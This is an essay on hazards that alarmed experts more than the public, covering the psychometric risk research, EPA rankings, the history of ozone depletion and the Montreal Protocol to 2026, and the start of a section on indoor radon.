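# Hazards That Alarmed Scientists More Than the Public

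## How researchers compare expert and public alarm

An expert–public gap is a difference between experts and the public in how serious they judge a hazard to be. Researchers in the United States began to measure such gaps in the late 1970s, during a long political fight over nuclear power. That fight shaped the result most people remember, the usual gap, in which the public is more alarmed than the experts. Some hazards show a reversed gap, in which the experts are more alarmed. The main candidates are the thinning of the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light from the sun; radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses; climate change; pandemics; and antimicrobial resistance, the spread of microbes that survive the drugs doctors use against them. A newer candidate is catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent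 loss of human control.

Whether a gap exists, and which way it runs, depends a good deal on how one measures alarm.

### Dread and unknown risk

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Decision Research, a group of psychologists in Eugene, Oregon. In *Facts and Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared 15 risk experts with 40 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and with smaller groups of students and businesspeople. Everyone rated the risk of the same 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Under the instructions in *Rating the Risks*, the group's 1979 account of the work, participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as risky.

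The participants then rated each hazard again on nine separate scales, such as whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether a mishap is likely to kill. This second round is the core of what researchers call the psychometric method. The scales overlap: people tend to think that the risks they choose are also well known and controllable. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, exploits the overlap. If $z_{ij}$ is the average rating of hazard $i$ on scale $j$, in standardised units, the analysis looks for two scores for each hazard, $D_i$ and $U_i$, and two weights for each scale, $a_j$ and $b_j$, such that

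$$z_{ij} \approx a_j D_i + b_j U_i$$

with as little left over as possible. The researchers then rotate the two axes until each scale depends mainly on one of them, look at which scales have gathered where, and choose names. $D$ is dread, the felt quality of a hazard that people see as catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and uncontrollable. $U$ is unknown risk, the felt quality of a hazard that seems new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood by science. Every hazard becomes a point on a two-dimensional map.

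League members ranked nuclear power first of the 30 for overall risk, while the experts ranked it twentieth. That contrast became the standard example of the usual gap. But League members ranked X-rays only twenty-second, while the experts ranked them seventh, and the experts also saw more danger than lay people did in surgery, swimming and ordinary electric power. So reversed gaps appeared from the start, in the same set of answers. The X-ray result is especially useful because X-rays and nuclear power both expose people to ionizing radiation. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), a companion chapter, the three psychologists suggested that nuclear power's link with nuclear weapons might explain why people dread it but often underestimate the risk of X-rays.

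The team found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' ratings followed these so closely that they seemed to treat "risk" and "deaths per year" as synonyms, whereas lay ratings followed them only moderately. Lay people also considered how many deaths a disastrous year could bring. Asked to suppose that next year would be disastrous for nuclear power, almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. Ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the League's risk judgments almost perfectly, but none of the nine scales predicted the experts' judgments.

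The phrase "almost perfectly" needs qualifying. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, objected that the model leaves most of the variance in perceived risk unexplained, that novelty contributes little, and that researchers had measured dread badly. Part of this disagreement arises because the Oregon analysis used group averages, which remove the differences between individuals. The two dimensions are therefore a fair guide to why a population worries more about one hazard than another, but they explain little about why some people in it worry more than others.

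### The EPA's rankings and the polls

While reviewing its priorities, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that some hazards alarmed experts more than the public. In 1986 its administrator, Lee Thomas, wanted to know whether the agency was focusing on the right problems. About 75 of its career managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems, counting only the risk that remained under existing controls. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other damage to health, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials.

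In the cancer volume of EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), indoor radon tied for first, based on an estimate of 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year. Ozone depletion ranked seventh, one place above inactive hazardous waste sites. EPA staff projected that ozone loss would cause an extra 10,000 skin cancer deaths a year by 2100, and noted that it would have ranked higher if the projection had been less uncertain. They estimated just over 1,000 cancers a year from the waste sites by scaling up from 35 sites to about 25,000.

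These figures are less certain than they look. Workers' exposure to chemicals tied with radon for first place, although the estimate covered only four substances and about 250 cancers a year. The group ranked it that high because workers might be exposed to more than 20,000 other substances. The staff acknowledged that they had relied heavily on professional judgment, and some disliked numbering the problems at all, since nobody could really distinguish between those ranked next to each other.

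In the EPA Journal's November 1987 issue, *Environmental Risk*, Frederick Allen, who had served on the task force, compared its rankings with Roper Organization polls from 1984 to 1986. The public's top three of 15 problems were chemical waste disposal, water pollution and chemical plant accidents. Indoor air pollution came tenth and the greenhouse effect last. The EPA's specialists rated hazardous waste a medium-to-low risk for the country as a whole, and they ranked global warming high for its ecological and welfare risks. Allen also noted that the agency's actual priorities, and the laws behind them, matched public opinion better than they matched its own experts' ranking.

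Allen put the difference down only partly to ignorance. The specialists had counted harm across the whole nation and had deliberately left out whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or controllable, while members of the public think about their own exposure and care about those qualities. He thought global warming was a special case because its consequences were distant, it had no single culprit and the public knew little about it. He expected people to rank it much higher once they had heard of it.

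Three years later, the EPA's outside science advisers repeated the exercise for *Reducing Risk* (1990). A committee of 39 scientists and other specialists from universities, state government, industry and public interest groups reviewed the staff's work against newer data. *Comparing perceptions of risk*, a compilation that draws on *Science* and UK government figures, pairs the advisers' unranked priorities with polls from the time.

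| Hazard | Among the science board's priorities | US, March 1990: "very serious" | UK, May 1989: "very worried" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | No | 66% | no figure |
| Ozone depletion | Yes | 60% | 56% |
| Oil spills | No | 60% | 53% |
| Nuclear accidents | No | 60% | no figure |
| Radioactive waste | No | 58% | 58% |
| Pesticides | Yes | 52% | 46% |
| Climate change | Yes | 48% | 44% |
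| Indoor air pollution | Yes | 22% | no figure |
| Radon | Yes | 17% | no figure |

Radon is the clearest case in these data of experts being more alarmed than the public. EPA staff ranked it joint first for cancer risk, but it came last in public concern among the 16 problems for which the comparison gives an American figure. The data show no such gap for ozone depletion. By March 1990, as many Americans called it very serious as said the same of oil spills or nuclear accidents, and a majority in Britain was very worried about it. Whether ozone depletion counts as a hazard that scientists feared and the public ignored therefore depends on the year.

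A later survey avoids one weakness of these comparisons by asking both groups the same questions. Most early psychometric work on risks to nature had used students. In *Characterizing Perception of Ecological Risk*, for example, McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic (1995) asked 68 students to rate 65 items on 30 scales. For a 2003 doctoral dissertation at George Mason University, M. W. Slimak instead drew a random national sample. His results are easiest to find in *Perceived Risk for 24 Activities*, a Project Learning Tree teaching resource that gives the average scores of 291 American adults and 148 EPA professionals on a five-point scale.

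The public ranked hazardous waste sites first and radiation fourth, while the professionals ranked them nineteenth and twenty-first. Population growth, loss of wildlife habitat and global warming topped the professionals' list but came sixth, seventh and tenth on the public's. Across all 24 items, the two groups' scores differed significantly on 13. The professionals were more worried about eight of these and the public about five, so within ecology the familiar gap, with the public more worried, was less common than the reverse. The survey found no significant difference on the other 11 items, including ozone depletion.

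The size of the gap also matters. Global warming scored 3.78 out of 5 with the public and 4.36 with the professionals, a real difference, but not one that shows the public was indifferent.

### Outrage, and three measures of alarm

Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, summarized much of this in the formula risk = hazard + outrage. Hazard is the expected harm, which experts estimate from its probability and size. Outrage is everything else about a hazard that makes people angry or afraid. Bostrom notes in *Risk Perceptions* (1997) that outrage includes qualities the psychometric researchers had measured, such as catastrophic potential and familiarity. Outrage can also be moral, and the EPA Journal quotes Sandman's observation that Americans had come to see pollution as "morally wrong", apart from any damage it did.

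The formula is useful because it separates hazard from outrage, which can vary independently. It can therefore describe both the usual gap, in which a small hazard causes much outrage, and the reverse, in which a large hazard outrages nobody. Radon is an example of the reverse, since the gas comes out of the ground and there is no company to blame. But neither term has units, and someone who infers outrage from whatever the expert estimate fails to explain can make the formula fit any gap. Researchers can use it to make predictions only when they measure outrage separately. The formula also takes the experts' estimate of the hazard as given.

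Researchers also use "alarm" for at least three different measures. Concern is what people say when asked about a hazard, priority is how they rank it against other problems, and action is what they do about it, such as testing a house, changing a vote or giving something up. Concern and priority can differ widely. In a March 1990 poll, nearly half of Americans called climate change very serious, but it ranked only twelfth among the 16 problems.

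People's actions can differ from both expert and public alarm. Thomas complained in 1987 that cities with strong support for environmental protection often fought the vehicle inspections that would have cleaned their air. It also matters whether people see a problem as national or personal. In the Roper polls, 76 percent of respondents called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16 percent thought toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health.

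Researchers who compare experts with the public often mix different measures, such as priority and concern, without saying so. The EPA's specialists produced rankings in 1987, which show priority. Its science board produced an unranked list in 1990, and the polls alongside it recorded public concern. Comparing the polls' 60 percent figure for ozone with the board's list shows that both groups took ozone seriously, but not which was more alarmed.

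### Who counts as an expert, and are experts right?

In a sharp critique of this literature, *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001), two psychologists who study expert judgment, reviewed nine empirical studies. They found little evidence for the common assumptions that experts judge risks differently from other people and that they judge them more accurately.

One objection to these comparisons is that some of the gap between experts and lay people may reflect demographics rather than expertise. The famous contrast over nuclear power rests on 15 experts of assorted backgrounds. No study had matched its experts and lay people on age, sex, education or culture, all of which correlate with how risky people judge things to be. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the problem with a survey about the millennium computer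 bug, in which 93 percent of the experts were men, compared with 63 percent of the lay group, and 88 percent were highly educated, compared with 41 percent.

Another objection is that researchers assumed the experts were right and the public was wrong. Most of the nine studies did not measure anyone's accuracy. In *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) could find only one earlier test of accuracy, again with 15 experts. They compared insurance underwriters' and students' judgments of life-threatening events. The underwriters did only modestly better, and both groups put the lethal events in roughly the right order.

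Experts also disagree among themselves. Bostrom points out that two specialists can rank hazards differently from the same data if one defines risk by the worst possible outcome and the other by the average expected loss. Experts' judgments also vary with where they work. University scientists tended to see greater risk in nuclear power than scientists who worked as business consultants. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, likewise found differences among toxicologists in industry, academia and government. Sjöberg argues that experts judge risks much as the public does, except when they are responsible for managing a risk, which they then judge to be drastically smaller.

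These objections probably weaken the case for reversed gaps, where experts are more worried than the public, less than they weaken the case for the usual gap. Managers tend to be biased toward calm, so their bias cannot explain why a specialist would be more worried than the public. Bostrom reports that the women among the scientists were more cautious about risk than the men. If that holds more widely, matching the expert and public groups by sex might widen a reversed gap, because expert samples contain too many men. Slimak's survey also avoids the problem of tiny groups, with 148 professionals and a random sample of the public. However, all his experts worked for one agency that deals with environmental harm, and people who choose such work may already care more about it.

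The doubt about accuracy is harder to dismiss. Thomson and her colleagues tested it directly with 36 experienced helicopter pilots and 28 trainees, all Turkish men from the same military academy. Each rated 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The trainees gave significantly higher ratings to five, including bird strikes and electrical failures, and the experienced pilots' ratings matched the true relative frequencies better. Expertise did improve judgment here, but the setting favored it, because after every accident an investigating committee sends its findings to all units and the pilots debate them.

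Work by Bolger and Wright, which Thomson and colleagues rely on, suggests that experts judge well when a task resembles their daily work and they learn how their earlier judgments turned out. Without either condition, we have no good reason to expect them to do better than novices. The EPA staff who projected skin cancer deaths for 2100 had measurements and a physical theory, but no record of similar earlier projections to check theirs against.

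## Ozone depletion, 1974 to 2026: from spray cans to a treaty

The physical theory behind the EPA's skin cancer projections dates from 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Until then, these gases had seemed a major advance in safety. General Motors had developed them in the 1920s to replace refrigerator coolants that could poison people or catch fire. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners and foam, to clean electronic parts, and above all as the propellant in spray cans. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity.

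### The chlorine cycle

CFCs are safe to handle because they react with almost nothing, and this was what worried Molina and Rowland. James Lovelock, a British scientist, had built an instrument that could detect traces of CFCs, and he found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Nothing near the ground breaks them down. They drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom, which then takes part in two reactions:

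$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

Chlorine and chlorine monoxide (ClO) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves a net effect of

$$\mathrm{O_3 + O \rightarrow 2\,O_2}$$

Each cycle turns an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen and leaves the chlorine atom free to start again. According to a 1970s estimate reported in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules this way. The cycle also uses up free oxygen atoms that could otherwise form new ozone.

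Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, law professor Sunstein cites a 1971 estimate that each 1 percent of ozone lost would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

In 1974 this was theory, and nobody had observed any ozone loss. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences later estimated that past CFC releases had removed about 0.5 percent of the ozone layer. Natural fluctuations of up to 5 percent in either direction would have hidden a loss of that size.

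### Spray cans, 1974 to 1978

Molina and Rowland held a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental law group, to warn the public, and called for a boycott and a ban of CFC sprays. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who worked on the later phaseout, reports that few scientists took the warning seriously enough to support it publicly, although researchers cited Molina and Rowland's paper 67 times in 1975 alone. The alarm therefore began with a few specialists rather than the profession as a whole.

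On November 20, 1974, the NRDC petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household goods, to ban CFC propellants. In 1975 Oregon passed a ban on CFC aerosols, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate CFCs. On June 17, 1975, Sam Johnson, who ran the household products company SC Johnson, announced that it had removed CFCs from its production lines. About three weeks later, the commission announced that it had voted 3 to 2 to deny the petition for the time being, because a federal task force had advised waiting for the Academy's report.

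*Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, SC Johnson's own account, presents the decision as one of conscience. It also shows that Johnson had little evidence, since he said at the time only that his scientists thought the hypothesis "may be possible". Another chief executive shouted at him in a meeting that he would ruin the industry. But the change saved SC Johnson millions of dollars, because its new propellants, propane and isobutane, were among the cheapest gases it could buy.

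The Academy's committee reported in September 1976 that CFC releases, if they continued at the 1973 rate, would eventually destroy between 2 and 20 percent of the ozone layer, with 7 percent the best estimate. The committee thought some regulation was almost certain to be necessary, but it saw little harm in waiting two years for better measurements. It estimated that the delay would cause perhaps fewer than five deaths a year, more than a century later. Federal agencies moved sooner than the committee had said they needed to. By the end of November, the Food and Drug Administration and the EPA had announced plans to restrict CFC sprays, and the CPSC had reversed itself and granted the NRDC's petition.

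Their ban took effect in steps. Companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on October 15, 1978, stop filling cans with them two months later, and stop shipping the cans between states in April 1979. Much of the change had already happened before these federal deadlines. On the day of the first one, EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reported that aerosols had released 511 million pounds of fluorocarbons in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a drop of roughly 41 percent.

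It is unclear how much of this drop consumers caused. The figure counts pounds of gas, so it falls whether a shopper changes to a roll-on deodorant or a company fills the same can with propane. The EPA said consumers might notice no difference in their favorite sprays because so many producers had already switched. When the agencies proposed the ban in May 1977, CPSC put annual American sales at 2.4 billion cans, about 11 per person, and half to two-thirds of those cans contained no CFCs. Sunstein, following a history by the diplomat Richard Benedick, writes that Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, but with sales this high, that is unlikely to be true of sprays in general.

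The best evidence that shoppers mattered is that American use of CFCs fell sharply before any federal rule was in force. World use had been growing by about 10 percent a year until 1974, then fell by about 15 percent in 1975. The whole fall took place in the United States, which accounted for roughly half of the total, so American use must have dropped by about 30 percent in one year. A recession may explain part of this, but Europe and Japan were in recession too and had no matching fall.

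Most likely, shoppers put pressure on firms, and the firms did most of the switching. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, reports that the market moved faster than the political system, with other consumer brands following SC Johnson until as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business was at risk. Shoppers gave up very little, since CFC-free sprays typically cost 8 to 19 cents less than the ones they replaced. People acted on a scientific warning, which is rarer than being concerned about one, but this is little evidence of what they would have done if the alternative had been expensive.

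Europeans heard the same warning but mostly kept using CFC sprays. Sweden banned CFC aerosols from 1979 and the Netherlands required labels, but most European governments relied on voluntary codes, and Sunstein describes the public in most of these countries as relatively indifferent. Manufacturers strongly influenced policy. Britain earned foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. The industry also warned that regulation would destroy tens of thousands of jobs.

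None of this explains why European shoppers behaved differently from American ones, since someone buying deodorant in Manchester had no more stake in ICI than someone in Ohio had in DuPont. European companies could also make sprays without CFCs, and Andersen and colleagues point out that they sold such sprays in the United States after the American ban. A more plausible explanation is that Americans had a boycott campaign, local bans and well-known brands that advertised against CFCs. If any public in the 1970s was less alarmed than scientists, it was the European one, though many European officials also doubted the science.

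### Falling estimates and an unpredicted hole

Expert alarm also fluctuated. The Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss rose from about 7 percent in 1976 to about 16 percent in 1979, then fell to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in a report published in 1984. The estimates changed because chemists remeasured reaction rates and modelers added reactions they had left out.

Policy changed with the estimates of ozone depletion. In 1980, with the estimate near its peak, the EPA proposed to extend its rules beyond spray cans and eventually ban CFCs altogether. DuPont helped set up a trade association to fight the plan, but Maxwell and Briscoe think the company hardly needed one, because the public and the press had lost interest once CFCs were gone from aerosols. As the estimates fell, DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives. In 1982, members of the American delegation to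 international talks said they would not have banned CFC aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

Meanwhile CFC use was growing again, and by the mid-1980s new refrigerators, car air conditioners and foams had more than made up for the decline in American sprays. The public had stopped paying attention after dealing with spray cans, the product it could see, and experts gave it little reason to start again. A reader of the Academy's reports in 1984 could reasonably have concluded that the scare of the 1970s was overdone.

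In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been thinning drastically every spring. Sunstein puts the decline at 40 percent between 1957 and 1984. Scientists had expected a slight loss over many decades, and no model had predicted anything like this.

Others could have found the Antarctic ozone loss sooner. According to Andersen and colleagues, instruments at Japanese, British and other Antarctic stations recorded a drop of about 20 percent in 1981, but none of the teams published that year's results or checked them with another station. Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, published the first report of the seasonal loss in 1984 but did not recognize its importance. The scientists who advised governments on ozone were not following the Antarctic data closely because their theory gave them no reason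 to look there.

The 1974 cycle could not account for the hole. Its second reaction needs free oxygen atoms, and these are scarce in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica, where the spring sun is weak. Besides, most of the chlorine there is normally bound up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, neither of which does much to ozone. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the missing step in 1986. In winter a belt of wind called the polar vortex cuts off the air over Antarctica, which grows so cold that clouds of ice and frozen acid form in the stratosphere. The two chlorine compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles:

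$$\mathrm{HCl + ClONO_2 \rightarrow Cl_2 + HNO_3}$$

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which react with ozone and form chlorine monoxide just as in the original cycle. There is now so much chlorine monoxide that its molecules react with each other, and no free oxygen atoms are necessary:

$$\mathrm{ClO + ClO \rightarrow Cl_2O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{Cl_2O_2 + light \rightarrow 2\,Cl + O_2}$$

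Each cycle turns two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules and releases both chlorine atoms. The models used for the estimate of 2 to 4 percent left out these reactions on cloud surfaces.

Farman blamed CFCs immediately. Andersen and colleagues, who admire him, concede that he went beyond his evidence, and other scientists argued for natural causes. He turned out to be right. In 1987 researchers flew aircraft into the hole and found chlorine monoxide. The following March the Ozone Trends Panel, an expert group convened by NASA, reported ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 percent over the northern hemisphere as well, and up to 6 percent in winter. Older models had predicted such losses only far in the future.

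This history makes it hard to judge the right level of public alarm by the latest expert estimate. Judged by the 1984 figures, the Americans who gave up CFC sprays in 1975 had overreacted, but the figures available four years later implied that they and everyone else had done too little.

### Montreal and DuPont

Governments had been negotiating for years. In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to copy its aerosol ban. This would have cost Americans almost nothing, and European governments refused. In March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared, negotiators agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed countries to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs.

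The discovery of the hole ended the deadlock. By 1987 the United States was pressing for a 95 percent cut while the European Community wanted only a freeze, and they compromised roughly midway. On September 16, 1987, about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol. According to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), they agreed to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze production of halons, related gases that contain bromine, in 1992. Developing countries received a ten-year delay and later a fund to help with costs. Trade restrictions put pressure on countries that stayed out.

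EPA officials had said that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, so the 1987 deal, which required a 50 percent cut over a decade, could only slow the buildup. The parties' later decisions to tighten the terms mattered more. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to the start of 1996.

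In 1975 DuPont pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, and it spent the next decade arguing that the research had not shown one. In June 1986 two of its specialists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran the latest atmospheric models with realistic growth in production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont announced its support for international limits. In March 1988, less than a week after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

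### Rival explanations of the treaty

DuPont's managers said they had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that this was the whole reason. The loss of the American aerosol market had left producers with too many plants, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than ten years. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a handful of large companies could make them. Customers would not pay that price while CFCs were on sale, so only governments could create a market for the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance between producers and environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

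The commercial motive is convincing, but it does not explain why DuPont acted when it did. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, and DuPont had responded by lobbying against regulation and dropping its work on substitutes. By 1986 the company also faced the ozone hole, its own scientists' projections and the likelihood of strict American rules that would not bind its European rivals. The profits also proved smaller than DuPont had hoped, because electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning without waiting for a DuPont product, and Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes.

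Sunstein gives the most weight to costs and benefits to the United States. He cites the EPA's estimates from the time, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| Estimates for the United States | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| All parties carry out the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 |
| The United States carries it out alone | 1,373 | 21 |

Most of the estimated benefit came from a projection that ozone loss would otherwise kill more than five million Americans through skin cancer by 2165. That number is doubtful. Another estimate that Sunstein quotes, for the whole world but only up to 2060, has the treaty preventing 333,500 such deaths, so the larger figure must depend heavily on what happens in the century after that. Even if the benefits were overstated a hundredfold, they would still exceed the costs. The argument also affected policy. When the White House budget office and the EPA disagreed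 over how far to go, a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers strongly supported controls, and a senior participant described it as a major break.

Sunstein explains consumers in a similar way. Skin cancer is easy to picture, and giving up a spray can is easy to do.

Sunstein's account is weakest on Europe. Europeans get skin cancer too, and CFC-free sprays were as cheap for them as for Americans, yet their governments held out for a freeze. Sunstein suggests that they may have misjudged their own costs and benefits. That may be so, but the theory that countries follow their perceived interests becomes very hard to refute if those perceptions are inferred from what the countries did.

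His published critics concentrate on the other half of his comparison, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 on climate change. Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”* (2008), drew on nearly a decade as a government official to argue that no agreed cost-benefit analysis drove American policy on Kyoto, because agencies differ in their mandates and values and politicians have other motives. That argument fits ozone less well, because participants remembered such an analysis settling an argument. Orszag and Dinan, in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), accept that perceived costs and benefits matter but object that estimates of average damage give too little weight to a possible catastrophe. Ozone policy gives their point some support, since in 1985, before anyone had costed the treaty, American officials were already basing arguments on the possibility of a sudden collapse in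 ozone levels.

Peter Haas, a political scientist, gave more credit to people than to calculations. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) he argued that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries formed a network with shared beliefs about the cause of the problem and the remedy, and that its members gained influence inside the EPA, the State Department and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Edward Parson, a historian of the negotiations whom Sunstein quotes, similarly thought the most important reason for the 50 percent cut was that a group of activist American officials took an extreme position and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad.

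Yet such scientists and officials were already at work in the early 1980s, but they achieved very little while estimates of ozone loss were falling. When diplomats met in Montreal in 1987, experts still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole. A network of experts may explain why governments had a demanding proposal ready, but not why they had become willing to accept it.

In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar asked why people learned something about ozone depletion but so little about climate change, when both involve invisible gases and difficult science. He argued that the ozone story fitted images already familiar from popular culture, of a shield that protects the Earth and deadly rays that get in when it is breached. He also called ozone depletion a "hot crisis" because it posed an immediate and concrete danger in everyday life,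 and he thought climate change lacked both advantages. Maxwell and Briscoe similarly write that a "hole" attracted attention that a "decreasing trend" never could have. The "hole" is actually a region where the ozone layer becomes very thin for a few months.

The dates complicate this explanation too. American shoppers turned against CFC sprays ten years before anyone had heard of an ozone hole. The image of a shield was already familiar, and American regulators wrote of the "ozone shield" in 1977, but it did not sway most Europeans. A vivid image can also convey danger without giving people much understanding of it. Sunstein notes that many Americans cannot tell ozone depletion and climate change apart. Ungar's argument therefore accounts for concern better than for action, and it explains little about the diplomats.

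Each explanation fits a different part of the story, so they overlap less than they first appear to. Cheap alternatives and an easily imagined disease fit the response of American consumers in 1975. The ozone hole, a focusing event that no theory had predicted, revived public interest and unsettled the experts. The prospect of new markets persuaded the leading American producer to support regulation. European policy changed last, and the commercial explanation fits that change well. By 1990, ICI had recognized the opportunities in substitutes, and the European Community was asking for a firm timetable to eliminate CFCs.

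Public and expert alarm about ozone depletion mostly rose and fell together in the United States over this period, which fits the 1990 poll. The US response to ozone depletion is therefore a poor example of scientists being more alarmed than the public.

### Recovery up to 2026

By 2017 the world had phased out 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. The forecasts of mass skin cancer were for a world without those controls, so their failure to come true does not make the warning a false alarm.

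CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so the ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole appeared. According to the 2022 assessment sponsored by WMO and UNEP, ozone should return to its 1980 values by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The next assessment could revise those dates, and its full version is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

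The ozone hole varies widely from year to year. In its September 2026 bulletin, WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the Antarctic was short of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. But ozone was below average in 2025 over a broad band from Greenland and Europe to northern Japan, according to *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, a report by Wang (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. WMO considers these fluctuations compatible with long-term recovery.

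On November 4, NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, ranked the 2026 ozone hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, more than twice the size of the United States. The agency's scientists attribute its size to an unusually large and powerful polar vortex, which gave the ice clouds more room to form. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the atmosphere still held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

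Scientists need long, unbroken measurements to separate weather from recovery in this way. WMO warned in September that the monitoring network is shrinking and that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

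## Radon in homes since 1984: official alarm and public calm

Radon is a better example than ozone depletion of a hazard that worried officials more than the public. The gas forms wherever soil or rock contains uranium, partway along a chain of radioactive decays:

$$\mathrm{{}^{238}U \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow {}^{226}Ra \rightarrow {}^{222}Rn \rightarrow {}^{218}Po \rightarrow {}^{214}Pb \rightarrow {}^{214}Bi \rightarrow {}^{214}Po \rightarrow \cdots}$$

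Radon (Rn) is the only gas in the decay chain, so it can move through soil while the other elements mostly stay in the ground. Its half-life of nearly four days gives it time to seep through cracks in a foundation. Heating a house increases this seepage, because warm air escaping from the upper floors lowers the pressure in the basement and draws soil gas in.

People exhale most of the radon they inhale. The danger comes from the metals it decays into, which cling to dust and lodge in the lungs. Two of them, both forms of polonium, give off alpha particles, which travel less than a tenth of a millimeter through tissue and so release all their energy in the cells lining the airways. An alpha particle can break both strands of a cell's DNA, and a cell that survives with a faulty repair may grow into a tumor decades later.

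### The Watras house

By the 1960s scientists had firmly linked radon to lung cancer in miners, and officials knew that houses built with mining waste could contain too much of it. Few suspected that ordinary houses could too. In December 1984 Stanley Watras, a construction engineer, set off the radiation alarms on his way into the Limerick nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Investigators traced the radioactivity to his home in Boyertown, which stood on the Reading Prong, a uranium-bearing rock formation that runs through Pennsylvania, New Jersey and New York.

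Chern, a former EPA press officer, described the agency's reaction in its magazine in August 1986. A colleague phoned Bill Belanger, the EPA's radiation expert for the region, with a reading of 13 working levels, which measure the energy of radon's decay products in air. Belanger asked whether the colleague had misplaced the decimal point by a place or two, because until then 0.1 had counted as a high indoor reading. The Washington Post's *Nuclear-plant alarms started concern* (2003) gives the concentration of the gas as about 2,700 picocuries per liter (pCi/L), where one picocurie is roughly two decays a minute. But the house next door had normal levels, as the EPA's deputy administrator noted in the summer of 1986 (Barnes, *A Nonregulatory Challenge*).

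Belanger advised homeowners to aim for 0.02 working levels, a figure the EPA had already adopted for houses contaminated by uranium mill waste. In a typical house this corresponds to 4 pCi/L, which in 1986 became the agency's action level, the concentration at which it recommends repairs. The level reflects what contractors could usually achieve at a tolerable cost, not a boundary between safe and dangerous houses.

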